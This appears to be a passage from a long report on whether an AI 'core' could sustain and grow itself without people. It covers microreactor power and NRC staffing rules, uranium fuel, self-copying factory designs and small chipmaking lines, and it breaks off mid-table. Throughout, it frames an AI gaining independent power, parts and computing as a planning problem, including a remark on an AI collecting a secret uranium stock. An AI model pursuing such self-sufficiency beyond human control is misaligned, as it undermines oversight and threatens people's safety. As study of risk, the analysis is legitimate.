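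Mark-0 sustained a chain reaction with almost no measurable output, so it is still far from a working power supply. John Wagner, who directs the laboratory where it ran, stressed that this was "not electricity generation", according to Patel's *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (2026). Antares had also run an electrically heated prototype at full power for more than six months. That tested the cooling system, which resembles eVinci's, but not how the materials hold up under years of radiation.

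Radiant's Kaleidos may have progressed further. Exchange Monitor (2026) reported in July that Radiant was testing it at full power in Idaho. This would be surprisingly fast, since Kaleidos was not among the four reactors that had reached criticality less than three weeks earlier.

In 2025, the data center company Equinix agreed to preorder 20 Kaleidos reactors, each of which would produce about one megawatt of electricity. Antares plans its first deliveries for 2028, to military and space customers. As of June 2026, no commercial microreactor was operating anywhere, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules*, so nobody yet knows how often one would break down in eight years.

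### What regulators allow

The NRC is making it easier to run a reactor with a small crew but still requires people. Its Part 53 rules, in force since April 29, 2026, allow smaller crews for operations and security, according to the American Nuclear Society. In May 2026, the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposed further rules, Part 57, for reactors like eVinci.

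Part 57 would relax the requirements most for reactors that stay within safety limits without any action by an operator. The company would train and test its own operators, who would work under a general license instead of being examined and licensed individually by the NRC. They would not need a medical examination. The NRC recognizes that very long periods may pass before anyone has to adjust the reaction by hand. Power Magazine reports that one operator might be able to oversee a whole fleet of reactors.

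The proposal would also let a reactor with suitable safeguards adjust its output automatically in response to outside signals, which current rules forbid. This would be useful for an off-grid data center, where the load changes whenever servers start or stop.

Even so, US law requires the NRC to license anyone who operates a reactor's controls, and each plant would have to follow an approved staffing plan. The NRC's practical reason for keeping people involved is that it cannot predict every emergency, so someone must have the authority to depart from the normal rules when public safety requires it. An AI running a reactor alone would have to make those decisions.

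The NRC has reviewed Westinghouse's plan for remote monitoring, but its comments are confidential, according to Jessup's letter *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Feedback Regarding eVinci White Paper EVR-PGD-OP-002* (2023). The final version of Part 57 was due by November 23, 2026. It was apparently still pending on October 22, when the NRC finalized a narrower rule about test data, according to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026).

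These rules matter to a core because they influence what companies build while people are still here, even though no regulator would be left to enforce them if everyone were gone. If a reactor must have someone at the controls, it may have switches that only a person can reach. One operator can oversee a fleet only if software can work the controls remotely.

### Could today's nuclear plants run unattended?

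U.S. federal rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever a nuclear reactor is running. The NRC's *Technical, Licensing, and Policy Considerations for Nth-of-a-Kind Microreactors* describes large reactors as complex designs that generally rely on active safety systems, which need power and working machinery. Some participants in online debates about whether AI could outlast people have claimed that existing nuclear plants could run by themselves for weeks or months, but regulators' documents give little support for this.

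No owner runs a plant unattended, so these documents do not show how soon one would stop. Automatic controls handle much of the routine work, so a plant with a steady load might run for days, perhaps weeks. But in the most common type of reactor, operators regularly dilute the boron in the cooling water to make up for the uranium the reactor has used. Small faults would also accumulate until one triggered an automatic shutdown, and nobody would be there to restart the plant.

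The electricity grid would probably fail first. A large reactor produces about 1,000 megawatts, and it normally shuts down if the grid suddenly can't take that power. It then needs power from outside the reactor to pump cooling water. Emergency generators can supply this, but American plants typically store only about a week of diesel. After that, the reactor fuel could overheat and melt, as it did at Fukushima in 2011 when the plant lost its backup power.

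The claim is more plausible for an AI that had prepared. The plant could keep running after the grid failed if it directly powered a very large data center and the AI could work the controls. It would still need robots to repair pumps and valves throughout a huge site, and new fuel within about two years. A reactor built to run with few people is a better choice for a small core.

### Computers and fuel for 20 years

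One eVinci could power about 240 of the eight-GPU servers that can each run a copy of Kimi K3. Each server draws about 21 kilowatts with ordinary cooling, so the calculation is

5,000 kilowatts ÷ 21 = 238 servers, or about 1,900 accelerators.

At full power, one unit lasts eight years, so running for 20 years would take three units in succession. Two would be enough if the core used an average of four megawatts instead of five.

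The amount of uranium depends on how much heat each kilogram yields. Over eight years, one unit produces

15 megawatts × 8 years × 365 days = 43,800 megawatt-days of heat.

Small reactors lose many neutrons through their surface, so they stop long before they have used all their uranium-235. Assuming a reactor this small gets 20 to 60 megawatt-days from each kilogram of uranium, one unit needs about 0.7 to 2.2 tons of uranium, and three units need 2.2 to 6.6 tons.

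One unit could last much longer if the core needed less power. World Nuclear News' *Pre-licensing milestone for eVinci* gives the fuel life as eight or more years at full power. A one-megawatt core would use a fifth of the reactor's output, so the fuel could in principle last 40 years. Turbines are less efficient at low power, but even if eVinci turned only 20 percent of its heat into electricity, instead of the 34 percent Westinghouse expects, the fuel would last 24 years. The sodium pipes, sensors and turbine might not last that long.

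Fresh fuel would also lose essentially nothing in storage, unlike spare batteries or rubber seals, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. The NRC (2025) decided that manufacturers may load microreactors with fuel at the factory, under a license, if the reactors have features that prevent a chain reaction. An AI's builders could therefore install all three units at the start and leave two switched off. Robots would then never have to move a spent reactor, which would be heavy and dangerously radioactive.

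### Nuclear power compared with solar

The solar design for a one-megawatt core weighs about 590 tons without its mounts, so it supplies 1.7 kilowatts of continuous power per ton. A reactor would probably supply much more per ton. eVinci's parts travel in shipping containers, which weigh up to about 30 tons each when full. If one unit with all its shielding filled ten containers, which is only a guess, it would weigh about 300 tons and supply about 17 kilowatts per ton.

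This tenfold advantage shrinks when power is needed for longer or the load is smaller. Supplying five megawatts for 20 years would take three units, which would lower the figure to 5.6 kilowatts per ton. The table compares the solar design with one eVinci running at a fifth of its full power, each supplying one megawatt for 20 years.

| | Solar panels and batteries | One eVinci |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 31 acres | 2 to 3 acres |
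| Weight | 590 tons plus mounts | 300 tons (a guess) |
| Power per ton | 1.7 kW | 3.3 kW |
| Main spare parts | 190 panels, about 30 inverters, a second set of batteries | Parts for three to seven turbine overhauls, drum motors, sensors, electronics |
| Enriched uranium | None | 0.7 to 2.2 tons |

The reactor would need fewer spare parts than a solar array, but each part would matter more. The core would hardly lose any power if one of 18,750 panels failed, but it would lose all power if its only turbine failed, until a robot installed another. A core with one reactor would therefore need a backup, such as a small solar array with enough batteries to run a few servers and the repair robots. Using only solar might be simpler in a sunny place. A reactor makes more sense where winters are dark or land is scarce.

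Fuel is the reactor's greatest weakness. A small infrastructure core could not make HALEU, so the fuel would be one of its vitamin parts. To make it, the core would have to mine uranium, turn it into a gas, concentrate the uranium-235 in centrifuges, and form the coated grains. Each kilogram at eVinci's enrichment takes about 42 kilograms of natural uranium. Even today's developers cannot just order HALEU on the open market, and Antares obtained its supply through an allocation from the Department of Energy.

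Governments also guard and track enriched uranium, so an AI would find it very hard to collect a secret stock. It could get solar panels far more easily, and if everyone were gone, its robots could take more from nearby roofs. They could not refuel eVinci from an ordinary nuclear plant, because the plant's fuel contains too little uranium-235 and comes in long metal rods that would not fit.

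## Two designs for factories that copy themselves

Any stock of spare parts runs out eventually, so a growing core has to make its own. Engineers have designed factories that could do this, mostly for space, where anything brought from Earth is expensive. One design starts with 100 tons of equipment on the Moon, and another with a 50-kilogram robotic machine shop. Nobody has built either one, but the calculations behind them show what makes a growing core large.

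### A 100-ton factory for the Moon

In 1980, a NASA summer study considered whether machines could build copies of themselves on the Moon. Freitas and Zachary (1981) described the main design in *A Self-Replicating, Growing Lunar Factory*. A spacecraft would land a 100-ton seed, and robots would unpack it over a year into a disc 120 meters across. The factory would then make 100 tons of its own parts a year, enough for a complete copy. It could use these parts to expand at its rim or to build a second seed and send it elsewhere.

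Mining robots that resemble front loaders would dig up the soil around the disc and tip it into hoppers. Chemical plants would separate the minerals and use hydrofluoric acid to extract the metals and other elements. Casting machines would pour metal and melted rock into molds, and lasers would trim the parts that have to fit closely. Assembly robots would put the parts together, and mobile robots would install the finished machines or use them for repairs. Paving robots would melt soil into slabs for the floor, and a roof of solar cells would supply power.

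The study's report gives a weight for each subsystem in its chapter *5.3 Feasibility*.

| Subsystem | Weight (tons) |
|---|---|
| Chemical plants | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Machines that make parts | 0.1 to 20 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse and vehicles | 6.1 to 7.2 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Total | 63 to about 145 |

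The factory would need between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal figure of 1.7. Chemical plants would use at least 80 percent of the power. The report also lists three tons, in brackets, for machines that make electronics, but its low total of 63 tons does not include them. The weight given for the solar roof also seems too low. Ordinary panels with a peak output of 1.7 megawatts weigh about 89 tons today, four times as much as the roof.

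Freitas and Zachary chose a mass of 100 tons before they had worked out the details. That was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and it fell between a 433-ton design for a self-copying starship and estimates of 15 to 107 tons for lunar factories that could copy only part of themselves. A much smaller factory would need a different design, because some equipment is hard to scale down. The smallest practical acid plant weighs about a ton, and their factory has two slightly larger ones. The one-year copying time was also a trial value. The subsystem estimates later proved consistent with both choices, so a 100-ton factory might work, but the true minimum could be much higher or lower.

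The NASA team also proposed a way to develop such a factory in four stages.

1. A robot builds a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy builds another.
2. The robot builds other useful machines from finished parts.
3. The robot gets only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and has to make the parts too.
4. The robot gets only rock and soil.

The team called making the second copy in the first stage the Fertility Test, because it shows that the first copy can reproduce, as the original did. The robots in Byrnes's scrapyard story would have to pass the same test. Industry has come close to the first stage. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a plant, opened by the Japanese company Fanuc in 1998, where a two-armed robot assembles smaller robots from supplied parts. An earlier Fanuc plant, which ran without staff for one or two shifts out of three,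 failed economically. A growing core would have to pass the fourth stage, or at least do the same with scrap instead of rock.

### What a factory has to make for itself

Freitas and Zachary divide closure, the share of a factory's parts that it can make itself, into matter, energy and information closure. A factory has matter closure if it can make all its parts from raw materials, energy closure if it can power all of that work, and information closure if it can control the work without outside help. A factory that people steer from Earth could have matter and energy closure but lack information closure. For an AI, information closure includes the computers it runs on.

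Matter closure raises three further questions, which the team called qualitative, quantitative and throughput closure. A factory that needs ball bearings but cannot make them lacks qualitative closure. If it can make them but has only enough suitable steel for half of those in a copy, it lacks quantitative closure. If it has enough steel but its bearings wear out faster than its one grinding machine can replace them, it lacks throughput closure. Most arguments about self-copying factories concern only the first failure, though any of the three would stop a core from growing.

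Designers close the gaps by adding machines, but each new machine has parts of its own. Suppose the original design has P kinds of parts, and making each kind requires an average of m kinds that are not already on the list. The total is then

P × (1 + m + m² + …) = P ÷ (1 − m),

as long as m is less than 1. With 10,000 kinds of parts at the start, the list ends at 20,000 if m is 0.5 and at a million if m is 0.99. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody knows the value of m for a real factory. Designers can lower it by using the same few motors, screws and materials everywhere.

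The world economy makes all of its own machines, so the list can end. Freitas and Zachary did not know how much smaller a complete system could be, and wrote that "the minimum size of a self-sufficient 'machine economy' remains unknown."

They suggested accepting less than full closure. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had found that a factory could make 90 to 96 percent of what it needed by weight. Earth would supply the other 4 to 10 percent as vitamin parts, such as electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. But those studies were of factories that made other products, so the percentages may not hold for a factory that copies itself. Even if they do, each 100-ton copy would need 4 to 10 tons of parts made by people on Earth.

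### How much soil the factory has to dig

A factory can also run short of a chemical element. Freitas and Zachary measured this with the extraction ratio, the number of kilograms of soil the factory has to process for each kilogram of new machinery. For any one element, the ratio is

R = O ÷ (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the machinery's weight, I is its share of the soil's weight, and E is the fraction that the chemical plants recover. They set E at 0.93 for every element.

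Iron makes up 13.2 percent of the soil in the Moon's dark plains. If half of the machinery is iron, R is 0.5 ÷ (0.93 × 0.132), or about 4. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million. If 1 percent of the machinery is copper, R is 0.01 ÷ (0.93 × 0.0000144), or about 750. The same soil can yield both metals, so the scarcest element sets the ratio for the whole factory. A designer could lower the ratio to about 4 by replacing the copper wire with aluminum, which is plentiful in lunar soil.

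Freitas and Zachary calculated the ratio for three lists of materials. One covered everything American industry used in the 1970s, and a shorter one covered the materials an average person uses, apart from fuel. The third was their estimate for the lunar factory, which they had designed to use common elements.

| Materials | Elements | Ratio for full closure | Soil for a 100-ton copy (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
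| American industry | 84 | 2,984 | 298,400 |
| Average consumption without fuel | 28 | 1,631 | 163,100 |
| Lunar factory | 18 | 45 | 4,500 |

The lunar factory would have to process about 12 tons of soil a day to copy itself in a year. A factory that used materials the way American industry does would need more than 800 tons a day. But for all three lists, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery is enough for more than 90 percent closure, because most of the weight is in common elements. In the copper example, 14 kilograms would yield all of the iron but only 2 percent of the copper. If copper were the only scarce element, closure would still be 99 percent.

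This kind of closure counts elements, not finished parts. More than a fifth of lunar soil is silicon, but having silicon is very far from being able to make a computer chip. A factory could therefore have every element it needs and still be unable to copy itself.

A core on Earth would have better sources of metal. Typical copper ore contains around 0.5 percent copper, about 350 times as much as lunar soil, and scrap copper wire is nearly pure. But good ores of different metals are seldom in the same place, which was Lee's objection about the mine in Chile. Using 18 elements instead of 84 would help with that too, since the core would need ore from far fewer mines, but its machines would be heavier or less efficient.

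### How fast the factory would grow

Each seed makes 100 tons a year, so N seeds make 100 × N tons a year. There is one seed in the first working year, and the number doubles every year after that:

N = 2^(T − 1),

where T is the number of working years. In the tenth year there are 512 seeds, which make 51,200 tons a year.

Both the NASA report and the web version of Freitas and Zachary's paper, which comes from an early draft, give the yearly output of N seeds as 100 times the logarithm of N. This looks like a mistake, because 512 seeds would then make only 900 tons a year, less than two tons each. The NASA report's own growth table uses 100 × N.

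Freitas and Zachary also describe a faster case, in which all the existing machines work together on the next one and each new machine starts work as soon as it is ready. Growth then compounds continuously, so the factory grows about 2.7-fold a year instead of doubling. In the tenth year it would have 12,367 seeds and an output of 1.2 million tons.

In the report's table, each working year takes two calendar years, so ten working years of growth would take 20 years on the Moon. This is presumably because the factory has no power during the two-week lunar night, as the weights include no large batteries. The calculation leaves out wear. If the factory had to replace a tenth of its machinery each working year, the number of seeds would grow 1.9-fold a year, and there would be 323 in the tenth year instead of 512.

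### A 12-ton start and a metallurgist's doubts

A later NASA design would start with much less. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) calculated that landing 12 tons on the Moon over about 20 years could be enough. The first set of machines would weigh about 7.7 tons and use 64 kilowatts. It could not copy itself, but it would make cruder machines from poor alloys, 2.5 times as heavy as the originals, and these would make better ones. After six generations, the industry would make everything it needed.

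Earth would supply the electronics at first. The third generation of machines would make 90 percent of the electronics for its successors, the fourth 95 percent, the fifth 99 percent and the sixth all of them. Metzger and colleagues found that this schedule mattered a great deal, because the weight of imports would grow exponentially along with the industry if it never made its own chips.

The 12 tons is only what rockets would have to deliver. The working industry would stay near 100 tons for several generations and end at 156 tons, with 60 humanoid robots. A faster version would land 41 tons and end at 40,000 tons, with as many as 100,000 robots. Metzger and colleagues point out that their 100-ton plateau matches the weight of NASA's 1980 seed. The match is weak evidence, because the earlier team chose its figure partly to suit the rockets of the day.

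Their result also depends on fast machines. They assumed that each 3D printer could make half a kilogram of parts an hour, but printers on sale at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds, a generation could take ten years to build the next. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70 percent of the time needs about six months to print its own weight. Casting would be faster, and the team expected to use it for most parts. If the robots took three times as long to assemble things, the weight landed would rise to 83 tons, unless the project took six to eight years longer. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough.

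Peter Marinko, who has spent his career in metallurgy and industrial process engineering, thinks such plans skip the hardest step. In *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), he writes that he knows of no study that follows the materials through every process, from raw soil to finished part. He was writing about interstellar probes, but two of his objections also apply to the lunar factory.

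The first is about furnace linings, which must survive molten metal and take another furnace to make. A seed could include its first lining, but linings wear out, so the factory would have to make more from local rock. One reader of Marinko's article recalled a chemist who had worked on this problem and thought it would take a decade or two to solve.

His other objection is that the missing few percent are the hardest parts. His example is the plastic insulation on wires, which depends on an oil industry. Readers answered that many asteroids contain carbon, that a factory could make plastic from carbon and water, and that glass might insulate wires at low voltages. Marinko had already noted that glass and ceramics are brittle and need quite different machinery. Nobody offered an easy way to make semiconductors.

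Marinko also doubts that machines could concentrate ores in space without water, air or gravity. A core on Earth would have all three, and it could start with existing furnaces and a large supply of scrap plastic. His objections are therefore weaker on Earth, except for the one about chips. He attributes the figure of 90 to 96 percent closure to the NASA study, but the study took it from earlier work on ordinary space factories.

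### The Autofac

Carl Feynman, an engineer who has worked on robots, supercomputers and AI, proposed a much smaller machine, the Autofac, in *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024). It is a metal shed one meter on each side that weighs 50 kilograms and contains a complete machine shop at one-fifth of the usual scale. A two-armed robot 30 centimeters tall works a milling machine, a lathe, a grinder, an oven and tools for drawing wire, rolling sheet metal and winding motors. The AI that controls the robot runs mostly in a distant data center.

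To make a copy, someone feeds the Autofac a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts. About five weeks later, a second Autofac is ready, along with a can of scrap metal and used oil. This is roughly the third of NASA's four stages, since the machine gets its metal ready-made.

To estimate the copying time, Feynman started with the year or so a skilled machinist would need to build a full-sized machine shop, then made three adjustments.

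- Machines at one-fifth scale have one-fifth as far to move, so each job takes a fifth of the time.
- A robot that never rests works about four times as many hours as a person.
- The robot is clumsier than a machinist, so each job takes twice as long.

The result is 1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or 5.2 weeks. That allows ten doublings a year, so one Autofac would become about 1,000 after one year and a billion after three.

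The arithmetic is right, but the allowance for the robot's clumsiness is a guess, and the growth depends heavily on it. If the robot took ten times as long as a machinist instead of twice as long, making a copy would take half a year. After three years there would be 64 Autofacs instead of a billion.

### Checking the Autofac's supplies

Feynman expects the Autofacs to build their own steel mills eventually. After that, people would only have to provide a "starter pack" for each copy, which he says would weigh about a kilogram and contain all the parts that are not steel. His own percentages give a higher figure. He puts the inputs at 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else. For a 60-kilogram package, that is

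- 55.2 kilograms of steel,
- 3.6 kilograms of lubricant and cutting fluid,
- 1.2 kilograms of everything else.

The pack would therefore weigh 4.8 kilograms. It would weigh close to one kilogram only if the lubricant came from somewhere else, and Feynman mentions that it might be made from carbon in the air.

Even 1.2 kilograms is a tight limit for everything else, which includes copper wire, grinding wheels, abrasive powder, clay for the oven, insulation, paint and all the electronics. If the robot and machine tools had 20 small motors with 30 grams of copper in each, that copper would take up half the limit. Feynman got his percentages by scaling down the materials used by the whole US economy, not from a parts list for a machine shop. The materials actually needed could easily weigh several times more.

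A system that makes its own steel has a minimum size. Feynman guesses that a mill has to melt at least a cubic meter of steel at a time, because a smaller amount loses heat too quickly. That is enough for at least 100 Autofacs. A mill that melted this much five times a day could supply 15,000 Autofacs, which together would weigh 750 tons and draw 45 megawatts. The system could run its mill less often, but it would still be far larger than a one-meter shed.

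Power is an even bigger problem. Each Autofac uses three kilowatts around the clock. At the ratio worked out for a one-megawatt core, it would need about 56 solar panels. Without batteries, these would weigh 1.2 tons, 24 times as much as the Autofac. If the machine could make panels as quickly, by weight, as it copies itself, it would spend more than two years on them. The five-week copying time therefore applies only while something else supplies the electricity.

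Feynman proposes steel windmills on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where he sees room for a billion Autofacs on 400,000 square kilometers. A billion would need three terawatts, which is nearly as much electricity as the world uses and works out to 7.5 watts per square meter of that land. Large wind farms typically produce one or two watts per square meter. At that rate, the wind there could power perhaps 130 to 270 million Autofacs. Feynman also thought that a windmill's output rises with the fifth power of its height, so one giant windmill would be far better than many small ones. A commenter corrected the exponent to about 2.4 and noted that the weight of material rises almost as fast or faster.

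The AI also needs computers. In the earlier estimate for Kimi K3, 16 GPUs could direct between 23 and 74 robots if each robot needed one decision a minute. At that rate, a thousand Autofacs would need roughly 220 to 700 GPUs, which would fit in part of one data center. A billion Autofacs would need hundreds of millions of GPUs, several times as many as manufacturers have sold. So the Autofac has neither energy closure nor information closure, and as Autofacs multiplied, they would soon use up the power and computing supplied to them.

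### What engineers said about the design

Feynman opened his argument by saying that the smallest system able to reproduce itself is the entire economy. A commenter replied that an economy could manage without pianos. It could also do without a thousand models of car and most colors of paint. The Autofac takes this simplification much further, with four sizes of screw and about six alloys. Other commenters thought it went too far, because industry has good reasons for using special materials.

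Cutting tools were one example, because modern shops cut steel with carbide, which the Autofac could not make. Feynman answered that machinists used to cut steel with hardened steel, and that a shop can soften a worn tool, reshape it and harden it again. A commenter pointed out that the best steel for this contains uncommon metals and is difficult to work with, while simpler steels wear out faster. Motors raise a similar problem, since their cores are made of many thin plates of a special steel. Factories stamp these plates out quickly, but cutting each one on a milling machine would take very long.

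Another reader asked whether each copy would be less precise than the last, which is also a danger for robots made from old car parts. Feynman had a better answer to this question. Between 1750 and 1840, engineers developed ways to make precise tools with less precise ones, such as rubbing surfaces together with abrasive powder until they are flat. An Autofac could use these methods in every generation so that its copies stay equally precise.

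The most useful criticism came from an engineer whose former employer had spent more than ten years trying to automate the production of metal parts. Its machines could often run for six hours or more without help, but people had to replace the cutting edges once or twice a shift and then spend 30 to 60 minutes adjusting the machine. When the metal came off in long strings, someone had to clear the tangles every 15 minutes. The company also bought automatic vehicles to carry parts between machines, but they sat unused for years. The engineer estimated that a reliable system for making almost any metal part would take 100 to 1,000 years of work by excellent engineers, and that this would still leave out electronics, plastics, lubricants and the production of raw metal.

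Feynman agreed with the description of current factories but expected a robot with two good arms to do most of those jobs. When the AI couldn't solve a problem, it would ask a person, and all the other Autofacs would learn the answer. Since the number of machines doubles every five weeks, the number of questions per machine would have to halve as fast, or the people answering would fall behind. Feynman hoped the questions would drop off this quickly but said he could not prove it. He thought AI below human level could run something like the Autofac, but one participant in the discussion thought the plan was infeasible unless the AI's general ability was close to human level. In a core without people, the AI would have nobody to ask and would have to solve every such problem itself.

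One commenter wanted a design a thousand times larger, which could include better tools and more kinds of material. Feynman replied that small machines copy themselves faster. A full-sized robotic shop would weigh 6,250 kilograms and take about 25 weeks to copy itself. After one year, there would be four such shops, weighing 25 tons in total, while a single Autofac would have become 50 tons of Autofacs. This is a good argument if supplies are unlimited, but when they are limited, a larger factory that can make more of its own parts may end up weighing more in total.

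### Growth on a fixed stock of vitamin parts

An AI without people could start with a store of vitamin parts, but nobody would refill it. If each new Autofac uses one starter pack, then one Autofac with S packs can become S + 1 Autofacs, and the number of doublings is

log₂(S + 1).

The table assumes that steel, power and computing are unlimited, that nothing wears out, and that each pack weighs 4.8 kilograms.

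| Starter packs | Weight of packs | Doublings | Time until the packs run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 tons | 6.7 | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 4.8 tons | 10 | 12 months |
| 2,000 | 9.6 tons | 11 | 13 months |
| 1 million | 4,800 tons | 20 | 2 years |
| 1 billion | 4.8 million tons | 30 | 3 years |

A thousand packs would allow about ten doublings, and a second thousand would allow only one more, which would take five weeks. Exponential growth uses up nearly any stock quickly, but it also means that a modest stock is enough for a large increase. With less than five tons of packs, one 50-kilogram machine could become 50 tons of machine tools in a year.

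Salvage would provide a much larger stock. A typical car contains copper wire, oil, chips and dozens of small motors. If each of the world's billion or more vehicles could supply one pack, that would be enough for about 30 doublings, which would take only three years at Feynman's rate of growth. But the Autofac would have to work with whatever motors and chips it found, which is much harder than using identical packs.

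Some packs would also go to replacing worn-out Autofacs. Feynman expects an Autofac to make at least seven copies before it wears out, which would take about 36 weeks. If Autofacs lasted only that long, keeping 1,000 of them running would take about 1,400 packs a year, even with no growth. Reusing the electronics and copper from worn-out machines would greatly reduce this number, because bearings and cutting tools usually wear out long before chips do.

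The AI could get more from its stock by making a larger share of each copy itself. If c is the factory's closure by weight, each ton of vitamin parts supports

1 ÷ (1 − c)

tons of new machinery. At 90 percent closure, a ton of vitamin parts is enough for 10 tons of machinery. At 96 percent it is enough for 25 tons, and at 99 percent for 100 tons. A lunar factory with 1,000 tons of vitamin parts could therefore build between 100 and 250 copies at the closure of 90 to 96 percent found in the earlier studies. Raising closure to 99 percent would allow 1,000 copies.

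It would therefore make sense to stop copying before the stock ran out and use the machines to make items in the pack. Suppose an AI used 500 of its 1,000 packs to build 500 Autofacs, and these could then make nine-tenths of what a pack contains. The remaining 500 packs would be enough for 5,000 more machines. Metzger's plan works the same way, with each generation making a larger share of its electronics. The machines would probably make wire, insulation and abrasives first. Chips would come last, and as long as each new machine needed even a few grams of them from the stock, growth would stop when the stock ran out.

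## The smallest ways to make computer chips

Chips would probably be the last vitamin part that a core became able to make, because the best ones come from some of the largest factories ever built. A few engineers have tried to build smaller factories. The smallest well-documented system is Minimal Fab (a fab is a chip plant), which Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) developed with more than a hundred companies. Its shoulder-high machines would fit in an ordinary room. They make working chips, but so far even the largest of these chips have only a few thousand transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, compared with 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

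### From wafer to chip in Minimal Fab

A chip starts on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon crystal. Large plants use wafers 300 millimeters across. Shiro Hara, who invented Minimal Fab at AIST, chose half-inch (12.5-millimeter) wafers so that every machine could fit in a cabinet 29 centimeters wide and 45 deep. Fifty of these cabinets would cover less than seven square meters of floor, not counting the space needed to reach them.

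Dust ruins chips, so ordinary chip plants filter the air in whole halls. Minimal Fab protects only the wafer, which travels between machines in a sealed container of nitrogen. In *Analyses on Cleanroom-Free Performance and Transistor Manufacturing Cycle Time of Minimal Fab*, Khumpuang, Imura and Hara (2015) measured the air inside and outside the machines. The standard cleanliness classes they report allow 100,000 times as many particles per cubic meter in the room as in the space around the wafer.

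The wafer goes through six steps.

1. A furnace or coating machine covers it with a thin film, such as an insulating layer of silicon oxide.
2. Another machine adds photoresist, a coating that changes wherever light strikes it.
3. An exposure machine projects a pattern of light onto the resist.
4. A chemical developer washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine removes the film underneath.
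5. Other machines add metal for wiring, or impurities that control how the silicon conducts.
6. The wafer repeats these steps for each layer. Machines then test the chips, cut them apart and package them.

Hara told the Russian trade journal Nanoindustry that five machines are enough for the patterning steps, 25 for making transistors and about 50 for a full commercial line. The line made its first transistors in 2013. In 2019, a circuit engineer from Japan's space agency, JAXA, used it to make a chip with around 1,000 transistors (*Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System*, 2019). Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300.

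Progress since then has been slow. Hamamoto, Yamazaki and Hara's *Control of NMOS characteristics in minimal fab SOI-CMOS* reports working circuits of about 1,000 gates (a gate is a group of a few transistors) but still describes the system as a prototype. The system's promoters plan to show three of the machines in a truck in December 2026 to teach students. Those machines will only print the wiring pattern, and a fixed laboratory can supply wafers with the transistors already made (GeekRadar, *Japan’s mobileFab puts a chipmaking lesson on a truck*, 2026).

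Minimal Fab can print features as small as about 500 nanometers (billionths of a meter) wide. Around 2017, its developers planned to reach 350 nanometers with light and 100 with an electron beam, but the limit for light was still 500 in 2023, according to 永田 (2023), in *ミニマルファブによるチップレット開発が進むか*, a review from a research center of the Japanese company Asahi Kasei.

According to Nanoindustry's report from a seminar in Moscow, Hara estimated that a line could process about 10,000 wafers a week, or one a minute around the clock. At that rate, the line would need several copies of its slower machines. For example, one prototype that adds impurities takes two to ten minutes per wafer. Even at full speed, a week's wafers would have no more total area than 17 standard ones.

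### What Minimal Fab needs from outside

Minimal Fab needs electricity, nitrogen, compressed air and a way to remove waste gases. A core could get nitrogen from the air with fairly simple equipment. The line also needs wafers, but an AI could easily store enough. One standard wafer yields roughly 400 half-inch ones, so a box of 25 standard wafers would supply the line for a week, and a few tons would last 20 years.

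Photoresist is harder to store because many kinds expire within about a year. The AI would have to make its own, which requires an organic chemistry laboratory and very pure ingredients. For electron beams it could use acrylic plastic, which is simple and keeps well but typically needs about ten times as much exposure as a fast resist.

Ordinary machines shine light through patterned plates called masks. Yokogawa's *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production* explains that this line's exposure machine instead uses a chip covered in tiny movable mirrors, so a new pattern requires only a new file. But the mirror chip is far more complex than anything Minimal Fab has made, so the system cannot copy its own machines, and the mirror chips would be another vitamin part.

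### What a leading-edge plant needs

The table compares Minimal Fab with a plant that makes the most advanced chips. The large plant's cost and number of machines come from *Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning*, a page by iFactory, which sells software to such plants. The large plant's figures for staff, steps and masks are typical industry numbers.

| | Minimal Fab | Leading-edge plant |
|---|---|---|
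| Cost | About $4 million to $6 million | $15 billion to $20 billion |
| Machines | 25 to 50 | About 2,000 |
| Staff | One engineer made a prototype | About 2,000 |
| Process steps per wafer | Probably 100 or more | More than 1,000 |
| Masks per chip design | None | About 80 |
| Smallest features | 500 nanometers | About 13 nanometers |

The large plant also needs a constant supply of pure water, gases, resists, metals and polishing materials. Some of its equipment comes from very few places. An earthquake in July 2026 stopped Tokyo Electron's operations on the island of Kyushu, which hold 91 percent of the world market for one kind of chipmaking equipment, according to the Japanese technology site XenoSpectrum.

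The best-known dependence is on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. An EUV machine hits droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second, and the hot tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Mirrors focus the light on the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it relies on thousands of suppliers to build them. Each machine draws about as much power as the whole one-megawatt core.

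Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took 29 years to replace the older method in leading chip plants, according to a TechInsights analyst who started working on it in 1988 (*The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography*). Substrate, an American startup, wants to use X-rays instead. But its light source would be about as large as an entire chip plant, according to SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, so it would not make the infrastructure any smaller.

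### What older chips would cost a core

A core could do without EUV if it used older chips. Nvidia's A100 (2020) and V100 (2017) were both made without it. The first three rows of the table use Nvidia's published figures for 16-bit arithmetic, and the last two are rough estimates.

| Chip | Silicon for the same computation | Power for the same computation |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1 | 1 |
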